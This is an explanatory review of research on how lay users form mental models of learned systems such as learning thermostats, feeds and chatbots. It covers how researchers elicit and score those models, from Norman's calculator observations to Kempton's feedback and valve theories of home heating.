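# Lay users' mental models of the learned systems they live with, and how researchers measure them

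## What a mental model is and why learned systems are hard to understand

A mental model is a person's internal account of how something works, whether a tap, a bicycle or a computer. People use mental models to explain what a thing has just done, predict what it will do next and decide what to do with it. Psychologists and designers began studying people's models of machines in the early 1980s. Many people now live with systems that learn, often from the people who use them, such as thermostats that pick temperatures, feeds that choose what to show, driver assistance, voice assistants and chatbots. Most of these people are lay users, meaning that they have no training in how engineers build such systems. What lay users believe about these systems, and how accurate those beliefs are, has become a research subject of its own. According to a workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues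 (2027), *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, use of the concept of mental models in research on people and AI has grown steadily since 2018.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events and guide decisions. The review *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts his example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that predicted the tides correctly but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. A model in this sense has to match the inputs and outputs of the thing it represents, but it doesn't have to look like it.

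The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of reasoning in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. He argued that people reason mostly by building a model of a situation and drawing conclusions from it, rather than by applying rules of logic. Someone who hears that the ball is on the table can tell at once that the table is under the ball, because their model already contains that relation. According to *What are mental models?*, a page by researchers who work on the theory, each model represents one possibility, and people get slower and make more mistakes as the number of possibilities grows. A device that may respond to the same act in several ways is therefore hard to reason about, even for someone who knows all the possible responses.

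The work on everyday devices starts from a different text of the same year, Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models*, which describes how he watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud. Norman insisted on distinguishing four things: the device itself, the accurate description of it that an engineer or teacher would give, the model in the user's head, and the researcher's idea of that model. Researchers on learned systems call the second of these the system model and compare users' beliefs with it. The fourth matters because nobody observes a mental model directly, so every finding about one depends on how the researcher drew it out.

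Norman then made six observations about people's mental models. The models are incomplete, and people have little ability to "run" them in their heads. The models are unstable, because people forget details, especially of devices they have not used for a while. They have no firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. They are "unscientific", in that people keep up habits they know are unnecessary. They are also parsimonious, in that people will take extra physical steps to avoid some thinking.

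The calculators show how the last two traits fit together. Norman's users pressed the clear key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need it. Some explained that there were several registers to clear, others that the machine sometimes misses a key press. These explanations were wrong for most of the calculators, but the habit was quite sensible because it worked on every model and nobody had to remember which ones needed it. Norman concluded that a mental model need not be technically accurate, and usually is not, but it must be functional. He was generalising from his own observations, some of them informal, and did not measure how common each trait is. His generalisations have lasted because later researchers kept finding the same traits.

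### Folk theories, and two ways to grade a model

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used the term folk theory for an account of how something works that a social group shares and that its members pick up from everyday experience or from talk. He contrasted it with the theories that specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments. A man who believes, from his own listening, that his fridge hums when he overfills it has a mental model. If his family and neighbours share that belief and tell each other so, it is a folk theory, and his mental model may be a copy of it.

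Researchers do not always keep to this distinction. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, found four definitions of folk theory in research on computer use. All four describe informal knowledge, but they differ on how intuitive it is and whether it has to include causes. Sanchez and colleagues complain that people in the field use "mental model" and "folk theory" interchangeably. The difference matters in practice because researchers have tended to ask different questions under each term. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that researchers who study folk theories consider a wider range of beliefs, including beliefs about the motives of the company behind a system, and care more about what the theories reveal of users' perceptions than about whether they are correct. Studies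 of mental models more often measure accuracy.

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional mental models, which tell a person how to use a thing, from structural ones, which also tell them how and why it works. Someone with a functional model of a thermostat knows that setting the dial to 20 degrees will bring the room to about 20. Someone with a structural model also knows that the thermostat compares the temperature of the air around it with the setpoint, the target temperature, and switches the furnace on or off accordingly. On most days the two models are equally useful, but suppose the bedrooms stay cold because the thermostat is beside the oven. The person with the functional model can only think to turn the dial up, while the person with the structural model can work out that the oven is the cause.

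The other distinction is between soundness and completeness. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrowed these terms from formal logic to grade the explanations that a system gives its users. A sound explanation contains "nothing but the truth" and a complete one contains "the whole truth". Applied to beliefs, soundness is the share of a person's beliefs about a system that are true, and completeness is the share of the truths about the system that those beliefs cover. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner turns when it bumps into things, keeps a map of the flat and has a sensor for stairs. An owner who knows only that it turns when it bumps into things has a sound but incomplete model. Her husband knows about all three features but also wrongly believes that it listens for footsteps to find the busiest rooms, so his model is more complete and less sound.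 Which model is more useful depends on what the person needs to do, and a single "accuracy" score would hide the difference.

### What a learned system adds

Engineers write part of a learned system's behaviour in advance, and data set the rest. The data often come from the user's own actions. Kulesza and colleagues note that such a program's behaviour is fully specified only after it has learned from its user. A learned controller is a learned system that acts on the world directly, for instance by setting the temperature of a room. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) starts from the observation that learned systems break two old principles of interface design, predictable output and easy correction of errors.

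First, the user cannot see the rule the system follows. Anyone who takes the cover off an ordinary thermostat finds a switch that responds to temperature, but a feed has no such part to inspect. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) relays a distinction between two causes of this. Sometimes a company keeps the rule secret, and sometimes experts understand the rule but it is too intricate for a layperson to follow. Publishing the rule would solve only the first problem.

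An intricate system can still be easy to predict. Popowski and colleagues note that most people could predict how a large language model would sort posts into political and non-political, although nobody can follow the billions of numbers inside it. People already have the concept, and the model applies it much as they do. In the researchers' experiment, 1,250 participants each saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no information about the algorithm, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm met three conditions: its concept came readily to mind, the concept was a single idea rather than a mixture, and the person and the algorithm applied it alike. When any condition failed, accuracy fell to near chance, even for algorithms as simple as counting certain words. The third condition nearly restates the result,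 since a person who applies a concept exactly as the algorithm does will predict it well. The first two are more informative, because they suggest that the difficulty depends much more on what a person would think to look for than on the size of the system.

A learned system's inputs may include signals that users don't notice giving. Popowski and colleagues contrast likes and views, which a social media site prints under each post, with dwell time, the number of seconds a person lingers on a post before scrolling on. Both kinds of signal can feed a ranking, but users can see only the likes and views. At home, a thermostat with a motion sensor can lower the heating because the hallway has been quiet for two hours, and to someone reading in bed, the heating seems to drop for no reason.

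Learned systems are also uncertain, but their behaviour tends to hide this. The music recommender that Kulesza and colleagues built for their 2013 study chose songs with 100 decision trees, each a chain of simple tests on features such as tempo and energy, and each fitted to a different random sample of songs. One listener's explanation sheet showed that 93 of the 100 trees had predicted the listener would like a certain Nirvana song. Most products show only the song. People who see the choice without the uncertainty will reasonably look for a rule behind it, and will then have to explain the wrong choices, perhaps as faults or as hints about what the system has inferred about them.

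The last difference, which has no real counterpart in older devices, is that a learned system changes because of what the user does. People learn how an ordinary appliance works by trying things. They can turn the dial up, listen for the furnace, turn it down again, and repeat the test next week with the same result. A thermostat that learns from the dial changes with each test, so next week they will be testing a slightly different device. Norman's users had unstable models because they forgot, but the owner of a learned system can remember everything and still have an outdated model. Companies also alter their products. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, argues that because social platforms constantly change, their users must constantly re-evaluate their folk theories. To the user, a change they caused looks the same as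 one that arrived in a software update.

### Four things a user may or may not know

There are, then, four things worth asking about any lay user of a learned system. A learning thermostat serves to illustrate all of them.

1. What the system senses. An ordinary thermostat has the air temperature and the position of the dial. A learning one may add the time of each adjustment, movement in the room and the weather outside. A resident who is unaware of one of these will find some of the thermostat's behaviour inexplicable, however well they understand the rest.
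2. How it turns what it senses into an action. This is the knowledge a person needs in order to say what the heating will do at seven tomorrow morning, and why it came on at six today.
3. How it learns from the user. Some acts count as lessons and others do not, and it matters how many repetitions a lesson takes and how long it lasts. Someone who turns the heat up once for a visiting grandmother would want to know whether the thermostat will do the same next Sunday.
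4. How to correct it. The remedy might be to turn the dial again, to delete an entry in a schedule, to wipe everything and start over, or to wait. For an ordinary thermostat the question hardly comes up, since turning the dial back undoes the mistake.

A person can know that a thermostat learns without knowing how to make it unlearn, or know where the reset button is without knowing what it erases. Eiband and colleagues, who reviewed 222 papers, drew a similar distinction. They divided users' knowledge into knowledge of a particular output, of the process behind it, of how to interact with the system, and of matters beyond use, such as how its makers develop it. Their "process" category combines sensing, acting and learning. For a system that adapts to its user, it is better to separate these, because a person may be right about the sensors and wrong about the learning, and mistakes about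 sensing cause different problems from mistakes about learning.

### Why accuracy matters, and when it does not

Wrong beliefs can do harm in ordinary use. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent, an AI system that edits files on its own, cannot read the files named on a project's "ignore" list. If the belief is false, the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

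Mental models also affect how well people can correct a system. In the 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues had 62 people use an adjustable internet radio for five days. Those whose understanding of the radio improved most were significantly more likely to get it to play what they liked. Keener listeners may have both learned more and tried harder, so the link is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if people have to know what a system responds to before they can correct it.

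*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) warns that systems that do not meet users' expectations risk poor long-term adoption and acceptance, as well as trust that does not match what they can do. Users may trust a system too much or too little, and knowing more about it does not automatically fix this. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people one of two videos about an AI writing assistant and planted language errors in its suggestions. One video explained only how to use the assistant, while the other also explained how it works. People who saw the second video understood the assistant better but submitted letters with more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect overtrust, since people who feel they understand a system may stop checking it.

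A wrong mental model can still be useful, as the calculator users' was. Kempton argued the same about heating. People who think a higher thermostat setting brings heat faster, as if the dial were a tap, are wrong about the mechanism, but he argued that they can make about as many useful predictions as people with the correct model. This depends, however, on the device not changing. Someone who turns an ordinary thermostat to 26 degrees to heat the room faster wastes some fuel at worst. A thermostat that learns from its settings can record the same turn as a preference for 26 degrees, and the mistaken belief then helps determine how the heating behaves.

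## How researchers draw out a mental model and score it

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a mental model in a form others can examine. Sanchez and colleagues sort these procedures into four families: researcher-led conversations, participant-led accounts, structured judgements such as tests, and things participants make, such as drawings. The families are based on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

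To see how the procedures differ, suppose a researcher wants to know what Ruth believes about the thermostat she has lived with for two months. It learns setpoints from how she turns the dial, and it lowers the heating when its hallway motion sensor has detected nobody for two hours.

### Asking people to talk

The most obvious way to find out how Ruth thinks her thermostat works is to ask her. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares topics and opening questions, puts them to every participant in roughly the same order, and follows up on each person's answers. An opening question might be "What happens between you turning the dial and the room getting warm?", and a follow-up "How did you find that out?" *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) suggests asking people to describe a system's main components or steps, and to imagine circumstances in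 which it might go wrong. The question about failures is harder, because Ruth can recite the steps from the leaflet that came with the thermostat, but she needs some idea of what goes on inside to say when it will make a mistake.

An interviewer assumes that people can put their mental models into words. Hoffman and colleagues broadly agree, saying that people may not be able to tell everything they know, or tell it well, but can describe how they think a system works when someone guides them in reflecting on a task. The result therefore depends heavily on the interviewer's skill, and two interviewers who pick up on different remarks will produce different accounts of what Ruth believes. Some researchers try to limit this variation with a fixed script, such as the Quick Association Check for home heating.

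In a think-aloud study, the participant says whatever goes through her mind as she uses the system, and the researcher says little beyond "please keep talking". Norman studied calculator users this way. A researcher might ask Ruth to set the heating for a weekend away. If Ruth mutters that she had better do it twice or it won't remember, she has revealed a belief about how the system learns that she might never have mentioned in an interview. The researcher assumes that what Ruth says reflects the thinking behind her actions, and that talking doesn't change it. The transcripts are also long and take a lot of time to analyse.

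Thinking aloud works best with devices that respond at once. A learning thermostat may take a week to show the effect of turning the dial, and it does much of its work while the residents are asleep or out. Researchers can instead show the participant a record of what happened, such as a video or a temperature chart, and ask her to explain it afterwards: "On Thursday the heating dropped at half past nine. Why do you think it did that?" The drawback is that she may not have thought about the event until the researcher raised it, so her explanation may not reflect a mental model she already had.

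Teach-back means asking the participant to explain the system to someone else. The researcher might say, "Your neighbour has just bought the same thermostat. Tell her how it works and what to watch out for." Ruth then chooses the order and the vocabulary, so the researcher's ideas influence her answer less than they would in an interview. If she leaves something out, she isn't necessarily unaware of it. Mueller and colleagues, drawing on research into conversation, point out that speakers omit what they think the listener already understands. Ruth may not mention air temperature because she assumes her neighbour knows that thermostats measure it.

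### Drawings and cards

Some beliefs are easier to draw than to say. A researcher can ask Ruth to draw her heating, with everything she thinks it uses to decide when to come on, and arrows for what affects what. The drawing may show whether she thinks the decisions happen in the thermostat, in the boiler or on the manufacturer's computer, which an interviewer might not think to ask about. Hoffman and colleagues rate diagrams as one of the richest ways to capture a mental model, partly because a person can draw any kind of relation between two things. The researcher assumes that a person's idea of the system has parts and links that fit on a page, and that someone who draws badly can still show them. Arrows are also ambiguous. One from the hallway to the boiler might mean "sends a signal to" or "lets cold air reach", so the researcher has to ask Ruth to explain the drawing.

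In card sorting, the researcher writes one concept on each card, such as "dial", "bedtime", "hallway", "weather" or "gas price", and asks participants to put the cards that belong together into piles and name each pile. The piles are easy to score by counting how often each pair of cards ends up together and comparing the counts with an engineer's piles. Sanchez and colleagues' examples of the method include a 2020 study of how drivers group the functions of driver-assistance systems.

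Researchers can learn little from the results about how participants think the system works. If Ruth puts "dial" and "bedtime" together, she may believe that the thermostat learns her bedtime from the dial, or she may just be thinking that she turns the dial at bedtime. The cards also supply the concepts, so she will put "gas price" in some pile even if she had never thought that a thermostat could use it.

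Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, list three ways a user's model can differ from the real system: it can lack something relevant, contain something irrelevant, or connect the right things wrongly. A procedure that only collects concepts can reveal the first two. If it also records which concepts go together, it can catch some of the wrong connections. To catch them all, the researcher needs to know the direction of each link, as in a drawing with arrows.

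### Tests with right answers

In a comprehension questionnaire, the researcher asks everyone the same questions and marks the answers against a key. One item might ask, "Which of these does your thermostat use to decide when to heat: the air temperature, movement in the hallway, the weather forecast, sound?" Questionnaires are cheap enough to give to thousands of people, and different markers will score the ticked boxes the same way. But the researcher has to know in advance which beliefs to ask about, and has to assume that people already held the beliefs they tick. Someone who has never thought of a motion sensor may find the idea obvious on seeing it in the list.

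Hoffman and colleagues describe two variants. In one, people choose whichever of several explanations or diagrams is closest to what they believe. In the other, the glitch detector task, people look for mistakes in an explanation. If Ruth reads that her thermostat listens for voices and doesn't mark this as a mistake, the researcher learns something she might not have volunteered. However, the researcher has to write plausible mistakes, and people can be good at protecting an oversimplified view with arguments that Hoffman and colleagues call "knowledge shields."

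In a prediction task, a person says what the system will do in a given situation. Ruth might be asked, "You'll be out on Tuesday until nine. What temperature will the thermostat be aiming for at eight, and how sure are you?" Popowski and colleagues used a similar task when they asked people which of two posts an algorithm would rank higher. Prediction tasks suit learned systems well because a researcher can score them by observing what the system does, without understanding how it works inside. They also come close to what people use a mental model for.

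A prediction task can distinguish two mental models only in situations where they lead to different predictions. One user may think her thermostat has learned how she reacts to energy prices, while another thinks it has learned her daily routine. Both will make the same prediction for an ordinary evening, so the researcher has to ask about an evening when energy is unusually cheap. Hoffman and colleagues therefore want researchers to justify their choice of cases. They also want participants to rate their confidence and explain each prediction, because a person can be right by accident. For example, a participant may correctly predict that the heating will drop at half past nine but believe this happens because the thermostat hears her turn off the television.

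A wrong prediction is just as hard to interpret on its own. Schrills and Franke give the example of an AI system that decides whether a patient has diabetes. A user may predict its answers wrongly because she doesn't know that it uses the time of day, which matters because meals affect blood sugar. Or she may assume that it reads glucose levels differently in people who already have diabetes, when its training data contained too few of them for it to learn to do so. Counting her wrong predictions would not show which mistake she had made, and a designer would have to correct each one differently.

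Schrills and Franke propose a task, not yet tried, to measure how well people can reconstruct an AI system's rules. Participants would look at a series of patient profiles, each with a verdict from a mock AI system that follows rules the researchers have written. One rule might be that a diabetes verdict becomes more likely if the patient is tired and has blood glucose above a certain level. After a set number of cases, participants would reconstruct the rules by choosing from lists, and the researchers would count the correct elements, the missing elements and the correct connections. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they would know the correct answer and could also plant a flaw to see whether people notice it. The main limit is that a mock system with a few tidy rules is much easier to reconstruct than most real learned systems, so the scores would probably overstate how well people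 understand those systems.

### Asking before, during and after use

A single session captures a mental model at one moment. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes people's mental models before they use an AI system, which rest mostly on prior beliefs, from those they hold after some experience with it. Since a learned system also keeps changing, researchers who want to track people's beliefs have to question the same people more than once.

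Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023), in *What you need to know about a learning robot*, did this with ten people with no technical background in robotics or AI. Each had to train a robot arm to putt a ping-pong ball into the hole of a small golf course in one stroke. In every round the arm made two movements, and the participant could mark either, both or neither as good by clicking a heart. The learning algorithm used these ratings to adjust the arm's movements.

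Before the training, the researchers asked participants how they imagined that a robot is trained for a task. They avoided the word "learning" so as not to suggest an answer. After the training, each participant watched a video of the session round by round, along with the ratings they had given, and explained why they had acted as they did. The researchers then repeated the opening question. They used the video instead of asking participants to think aloud while training the robot, because they expected that participants who did not have to do both at once would be freer to comment on the system behind the movements.

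At the start, the ten participants described various ways of training a robot. At the end, their answers still differed but were much closer to the kind of training they had just done. They may have learned from the experience, but the researchers had also told them that the robot's training relied on their ratings, and had then gone through the session with them in detail. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show how much of the change came from using the robot and how much from the briefing and the interview.

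### From answers to scores

Researchers can analyse ticked boxes directly, but they first have to code interviews. They transcribe the recording, split the transcript into separate statements and give each statement a label from a list they have defined. Labels for Ruth's interview might include "believes it senses movement" and "believes it learns from one turn of the dial".

Hoffman and colleagues show how to do this in detail with an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control. They break it down into ten concepts, such as the speed of the car, seven relations, such as "mounted on", and six propositions that combine them, such as "the control unit calculates the car's speed". They do the same with a user's explanation and calculate the percentage of the expert's concepts, relations and propositions that appear in it. They suggest that this percentage could indicate how complete the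 user's model is.

Coding involves judgement. Suppose Ruth says that the thermostat "hears when we've gone out". One coder may mark this as false, because the thermostat has no microphone. Another may give her credit for knowing that it notices when the house is empty. For this reason, two people often code the same statements separately and then work out how far they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two coders who label at random will sometimes agree by luck:

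kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 40 statements is true or false, and they agree on 34, so the observed agreement is 34/40, or 85%. Each coder marked half of the statements as true. By chance, both would say "true" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of statements and both would say "false" on another 25%, so the chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, meaning the coders achieved 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance. By a widely used convention, values between about 0.6 and 0.8 count as substantial agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

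The same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17 if each coder had marked 36 of the 40 statements as true, because chance agreement would then be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This can easily happen when nearly all participants hold the same belief. A high kappa also does not show that the coders are right, since two coders who misunderstand the thermostat in the same way can agree perfectly.

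Once the coders have settled what a person believes, the researchers compare those beliefs with the system model. For another example, suppose the researchers listed ten relevant facts about Ruth's thermostat and she expressed six beliefs in her interview.

| What Ruth believes | True? | Matching fact in the system model |
|---|---|---|
| It measures the temperature of the air | Yes | It senses the air temperature |
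| It remembers when I turn the dial | Yes | It records the time of each turn |
| It starts early so that the house is warm when I get up | Yes | It heats in advance of a scheduled time |
| It picks up a habit after I've done the same thing a couple of times | Yes | It adds a setting after two similar turns |
| It hears when we've gone out | No | None |
| It heats faster if I turn the dial further | No | None |

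Four of her six beliefs are true, so the soundness of her model is 4/6, or 67%. Those four beliefs cover four of the ten facts, so its completeness is 4/10, or 40%. The six facts she missed are that the thermostat senses movement, lowers the heating after two quiet hours, switches the boiler off when the room reaches the setpoint, treats weekdays and weekends separately, lets a newer habit replace an older one, and lets her delete a setting in the app.

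The percentages are less exact than they look. If the researchers had listed 20 facts, Ruth's completeness would have fallen to 20% without any change in what she knows. If she hadn't mentioned the two things she was wrong about, her soundness would have been 100%, so the measure favours people who say little. An interviewer who keeps probing will tend to raise completeness and may lower soundness. The scores also count all facts equally, although some matter far more to Ruth. She doesn't know how to delete a setting, so she wouldn't know how to correct the thermostat if it learned something she dislikes. Separate scores for sensing, acting, learning and correcting would show this.

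Researchers also have to build the system model. Beierling and colleagues asked more than 60 experts on the robot's learning algorithm to explain it for lay users. Nineteen replied, and nine gave usable explanations. The researchers showed these to lay users, who found concepts they did not understand in nearly all of them. The researchers therefore cut the explanations down by merging words with the same meaning, such as "motion" and "movement", and dropping any concept that the experts had mentioned fewer than three times in total or that only one expert had mentioned. They arranged the remaining concepts in a map, joined by four relations ("has", "gets", "produces" and "does"), made a similar map from what the ten lay users had said, and compared the two.

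They sorted the concepts into four groups:

- Known: both maps contained the concept with the same meaning. Lay users understood that the algorithm varied its movements at random and that it had parameters and weights.
- Misunderstood: lay users mentioned the concept but in the wrong role. They knew that they were giving ratings but not what the algorithm did with them, and some of them credited the robot with knowledge.
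- Missing: only the experts mentioned it. Lay users talked about learning only as something humans do, and none of them mentioned the basic movement units that the algorithm adjusts.
- Irrelevant: only the lay users mentioned it. Most of this concerned the task, such as the ball, the cup, and the speed and direction of the stroke.

The "misunderstood" group improves on marking beliefs true or false because it has a place for half-right ideas, such as Ruth's idea that her thermostat hears. The "irrelevant" group is more questionable. The experts had explained the algorithm without reference to any task, so anything the lay users said about golf was bound to fall outside the experts' map. Yet someone deciding which of two strokes is better has good reason to think about speed and direction.

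Christian Schulz makes a general objection of this kind. He argues that work on mental models in computing always puts the developer's or researcher's perspective above the everyday user's. He is right about relevance, since whoever writes the list of facts decides what is worth knowing, and users might write a different list. The objection is much weaker when applied to truth. Whether Ruth's thermostat contains a microphone does not depend on anybody's perspective, and if she wrongly believes it has one, she may stop talking in her own hallway for no reason.

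### What 88 studies did

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. For each study, they recorded how the researchers defined and elicited mental models and what type of mental model their method presupposed, then examined how these varied with the type of AI system. The review shares its main title, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, with the later workshop proposal that Sanchez also led. *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents* (Cena and Grasso, 2025) covers only chatbots and voice assistants.

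In some of the 88 studies, researchers evaluated what people understood of one particular system. In others, they elicited lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as what people think AI is. Researchers can score beliefs for soundness and completeness only when there is a particular system to check them against. If Ruth says that "these things are always learning about you", her statement is true of some products and false of others, so a researcher can describe it but not really score it.

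Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy also found that the usual division between functional and structural models is too narrow. Researchers had also studied how people understand AI systems by analogy with something familiar, or by treating the system as if it were a person. These models are hard to score. Somebody who says that a chatbot is like a keen new intern is expressing many expectations, such as that it will try hard, be embarrassed to admit ignorance and improve with practice. Some of these may predict the chatbot's behaviour well even though they are all false as descriptions of how it works inside. A questionnaire about the system's components would miss these expectations.

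They found that the type of system and the habits of each research community shaped the choice of method more than any theory of what a mental model is, especially in studies of predictive and explainable AI and of self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. Differences between fields' findings may therefore be partly due to their methods. If researchers gave drivers questionnaires but interviewed smart speaker owners, and the drivers seemed to know less, nobody could tell whether they really did.

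The three researchers derive nine practical guidelines from these findings, meant to help others choose elicitation methods more deliberately and make their studies more transparent and easier to compare. It is too early to say whether other researchers will follow them. The workshop proposal, from later in 2026, still lists as an open question whether anyone can meaningfully compare elicited models within a study, let alone across studies. Its organisers plan to have participants pair up and elicit each other's models of a coding agent or an image generator, choosing freely among several methods.

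Sanchez and colleagues also ask which methods suit AI agents that act on a person's behalf across files, applications and websites. Users don't see much of what these agents do, so thinking aloud is likely to reveal little. Replaying a record of the agent's actions may work better.

### Where the measurements go wrong

An interview may create the model it seems to record. If Ruth has never wondered why her heating drops at half past nine, she will still answer when a researcher asks, probably with a sensible explanation she comes up with on the spot. Researchers can't tell from the transcript whether a belief has guided her for weeks or is ten seconds old. Mueller and colleagues warn that experimental procedures in general, not just interviews, implicitly require participants to explain the system to themselves. Hoffman and colleagues cite a good deal of research showing that self-explanation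 improves understanding, so participants whose models are elicited three times will, to some extent, learn about the system from the study itself.

Besides avoiding the word "learning", Beierling and colleagues told participants that their answers did not have to be correct, asked about an expert concept only after a participant had brought up that concept or a related one, and took care not to suggest answers. These precautions limit what participants learn from the researcher, but they can't stop people from working things out as they talk. A comparison group that answers only the final questions would show how much the earlier sessions had taught participants. To save effort, Hoffman and colleagues recommend eliciting models from a representative group of 10 to 12 participants and, if the quality of their models correlates with their performance, measuring only performance in later studies.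 This would also avoid asking later participants questions that might change their understanding.

People also overrate their own understanding. Hoffman and colleagues note that this weakens methods that ask people to look back on a task or to pick the explanation closest to their beliefs. It is an even greater problem when researchers simply ask people whether they understand. Hoffman and colleagues built a rating scale for how satisfied people are with an explanation, with items on whether they understand it and whether it seems complete. Eight volunteers used it to rate explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. Good explanations scored about 43 points on average. Bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements, still scored 30, and with so few raters the difference fell just short of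 statistical significance. As its designers intended, the scale measures how people feel about an explanation, so using it to measure accuracy would reward confidence.

The standard remedy for overconfidence is to make people spell out what they know. Someone who is sure she understands her thermostat often becomes less sure when she has to explain why it comes on at six. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend a shorter exercise called ShadowBox Lite. The participant reads a question, such as how a car's cruise control works, together with a proposed answer. She lists what is good and bad about that answer, then compares her list with an expert's. Both exercises correct overconfidence by teaching people something, so they make it harder to know what people believed before the study. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting predictions and confidence ratings before asking for explanations.

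What people say may also differ from what they do. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of knowledge work, found that people often described their stance towards humanlike conversational agents differently from how they related to them in the interaction. Someone may say that a chatbot is only a tool and still bargain with it as if it were a colleague. An interviewer would then record that the person sees the chatbot as a tool, although assuming that they see it as a colleague would better predict what they do next.

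The mismatch can also go the other way. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even wrong understanding of it. In a 2002 study they also cite, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. They advise using more than one method, and Mueller and colleagues favour combining prediction tasks with interviews afterwards. Replaying a video, as Beierling and colleagues did, is another good way to do this, because participants have to explain what they actually did rather than what they think they usually do.

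Two methods can disagree and both be accurate. A person may know the textbook account of her heating but still act on a rule of thumb that has served her well, in which case an interview would capture the first and a record of her behaviour the second. Behaviour can also be ambiguous. If the thermostat's log shows that Ruth turned the dial to 26 degrees on a cold evening, she may believe that a higher setting heats the room faster, or she may want the room at 26 degrees. The researcher cannot tell which from the log alone.

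## Interviews and behaviour records on ordinary thermostats

Nearly all later work on what people think a thermostat does starts from Kempton's 1986 study of home heating. Kempton, an anthropologist, chose thermostats for practical reasons. Schools do not teach how they work, so people's beliefs about them come from experience and talk. Many people adjust theirs more than once a day, so they must be following some principle. Adjusting a thermostat also means turning one dial, which an instrument can record automatically. Kempton estimated, very roughly, that changes in thermostat use since the 1973 oil embargo were saving American households $5 billion a year.

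Kempton had three sets of data. Exploratory interviews with 30 Michigan households covered energy use in general and often touched on thermostats only briefly. Another eight interviews, with 12 people, focused on comfort and the thermostat. Researchers at Princeton had also recorded the thermostat setting every hour for two years in 26 identical New Jersey townhouses, home to upper-middle-class families. Kempton never interviewed these families, so he had to guess how the beliefs he found in Michigan related to the behaviour recorded in New Jersey.

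### The feedback theory and the valve theory

People who hold the feedback theory think that the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. They think the furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. A Michigan farmer explained that once his heating reached the temperature he wanted, "she'll kick off automatically", and then kick on and off to stay there. From remarks like this, and others about the thermostat "feeling" the cold, Kempton inferred that the theory draws on a metaphor in which a little person sits at the furnace switch and works it according to how warm the room feels.

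People who hold the valve theory think the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out, as a tap controls the flow of water. In this theory, nothing senses the room's temperature, so residents must keep the house at a steady temperature themselves.

Kempton's clearest example of the valve theory was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties. Bill said he could not describe a thermostat technically, but when Kempton asked how it worked in relation to what he did with it, he immediately compared it to "stepping on the gas pedal", because the further you push the lever, the more power the system puts out.

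A single comparison might be a figure of speech, so Kempton checked whether the same idea ran through the rest of Bill's thinking, and all of Bill's answers fit it. Asked what he would do in a cold house, Bill said he might turn the heating up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down. Asked what kept the house at an even temperature, he said the heat coming in had to equal the heat disappearing, and that he balanced the two himself by finding a moderate setting. Kempton also asked which other devices worked the same way. Bill named electric mixers, the gas pedal and the tap, and said light switches were different. Kempton had prompted this last answer by suggesting a gas burner as an example, but Bill thought of the pedal himself.

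Bill did not always act on his theory. He had what he called a Puritan feeling that turning the dial up high was sinful, and that he ought to set it to the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold until the house warmed. When he acted on this feeling, he used the thermostat just as someone with the feedback theory would.

During the interview, he remembered that his parents' furnace had gone on and off by itself at night, and worked out that some sophisticated thermostats might measure the temperature. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had soon forgotten this idea and had probably gone back to his old ways. Three other people said they had repeatedly failed to convince their spouses that turning the thermostat up does not heat the house faster. Kempton thinks they failed because they tried to correct one belief when they needed to replace a whole theory that worked well enough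 for the person who held it.

Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. He had no national survey, so he based the figure on three small sources. Two of the 12 people in his focused interviews described the full theory, and at least three more described part of it. In a study of 38 Welsh homes, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up sooner if they turned the thermostat all the way up. When researchers asked 43 college students in Massachusetts to imagine coming home to a cold house, between 24% and 46% said they would set the dial above the temperature they wanted.

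The percentage among students varied widely depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about beforehand, so some students were probably working out an answer on the spot. People could also answer the Welsh and Massachusetts questions, which called for a prediction or an action, without any theory of valves. Kempton guessed that most people held a mixture of the two theories, but he had no formal data to support this.

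### Does the valve theory work in daily life?

Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct and the valve theory as wrong. Kempton replied that the question should be put to people who use thermostats, and that they can make about as many useful predictions with the valve theory as with the feedback theory.

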